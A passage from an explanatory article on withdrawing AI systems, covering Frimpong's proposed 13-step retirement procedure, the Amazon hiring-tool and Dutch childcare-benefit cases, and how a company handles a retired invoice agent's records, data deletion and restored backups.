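Frimpong also proposes a 13-step procedure for withdrawing an AI system. It starts with a formal decision and includes preserving the system's outputs, checking records and workflows, offering redress and naming someone responsible for the remaining risk.

The categories are useful as a checklist, but nobody has shown that the procedure works. Frimpong illustrates it with two cases but does not test it. The first case is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after it learned to favour men. Frimpong admits that no public evidence shows whether the tool influenced Amazon's hiring afterwards.

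The second case is much better documented. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible childcare-benefit fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, and later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Harm can therefore long outlast the system, but much of the harm in this case came from decisions officials made while the algorithm was in use. It is unclear from this case whether a better withdrawal procedure would have helped. Neither system was an agent with its own credentials.

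Frimpong also warns that the procedure could help anyone who sues, because it asks an organisation to document its own failure and name the person responsible. Frimpong therefore expects organisations to adopt the procedure only if regulators or large customers require it, and argues that people who report failures honestly need some protection. A clerk who admits in an internal review that they stopped checking account numbers needs it just as much.

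### Deleting data and keeping records

The company can't delete everything the agent left behind. Auditors may ask who approved a payment, and a supplier may sue years later. Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, the EU AI Act will also require deployers of those systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. But EU data-protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and the invoice agent's memory may contain years of employees' emails.

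Kushwaha recommends keeping a retired agent's record in read-only form, for a period that complies with any duty to limit stored data. The agent's other data needs separate decisions. The company has good reason to keep the payment log, the approvals, the final configuration and the evidence of the breach, but little reason to keep a searchable copy of the whole mailbox once investigators have extracted the relevant messages. No working credentials should go into the archive except the temporary copies used in the scan. Each kind of record needs a deletion date, which the company's lawyers can suspend while a dispute is open.

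If a company restores a server from a backup made before an agent's removal, it may also restore the agent's account, schedules and access-list entries. Before each restored server reconnects to the network, software should therefore check it against the list of retired agents and remove anything that belongs to them.
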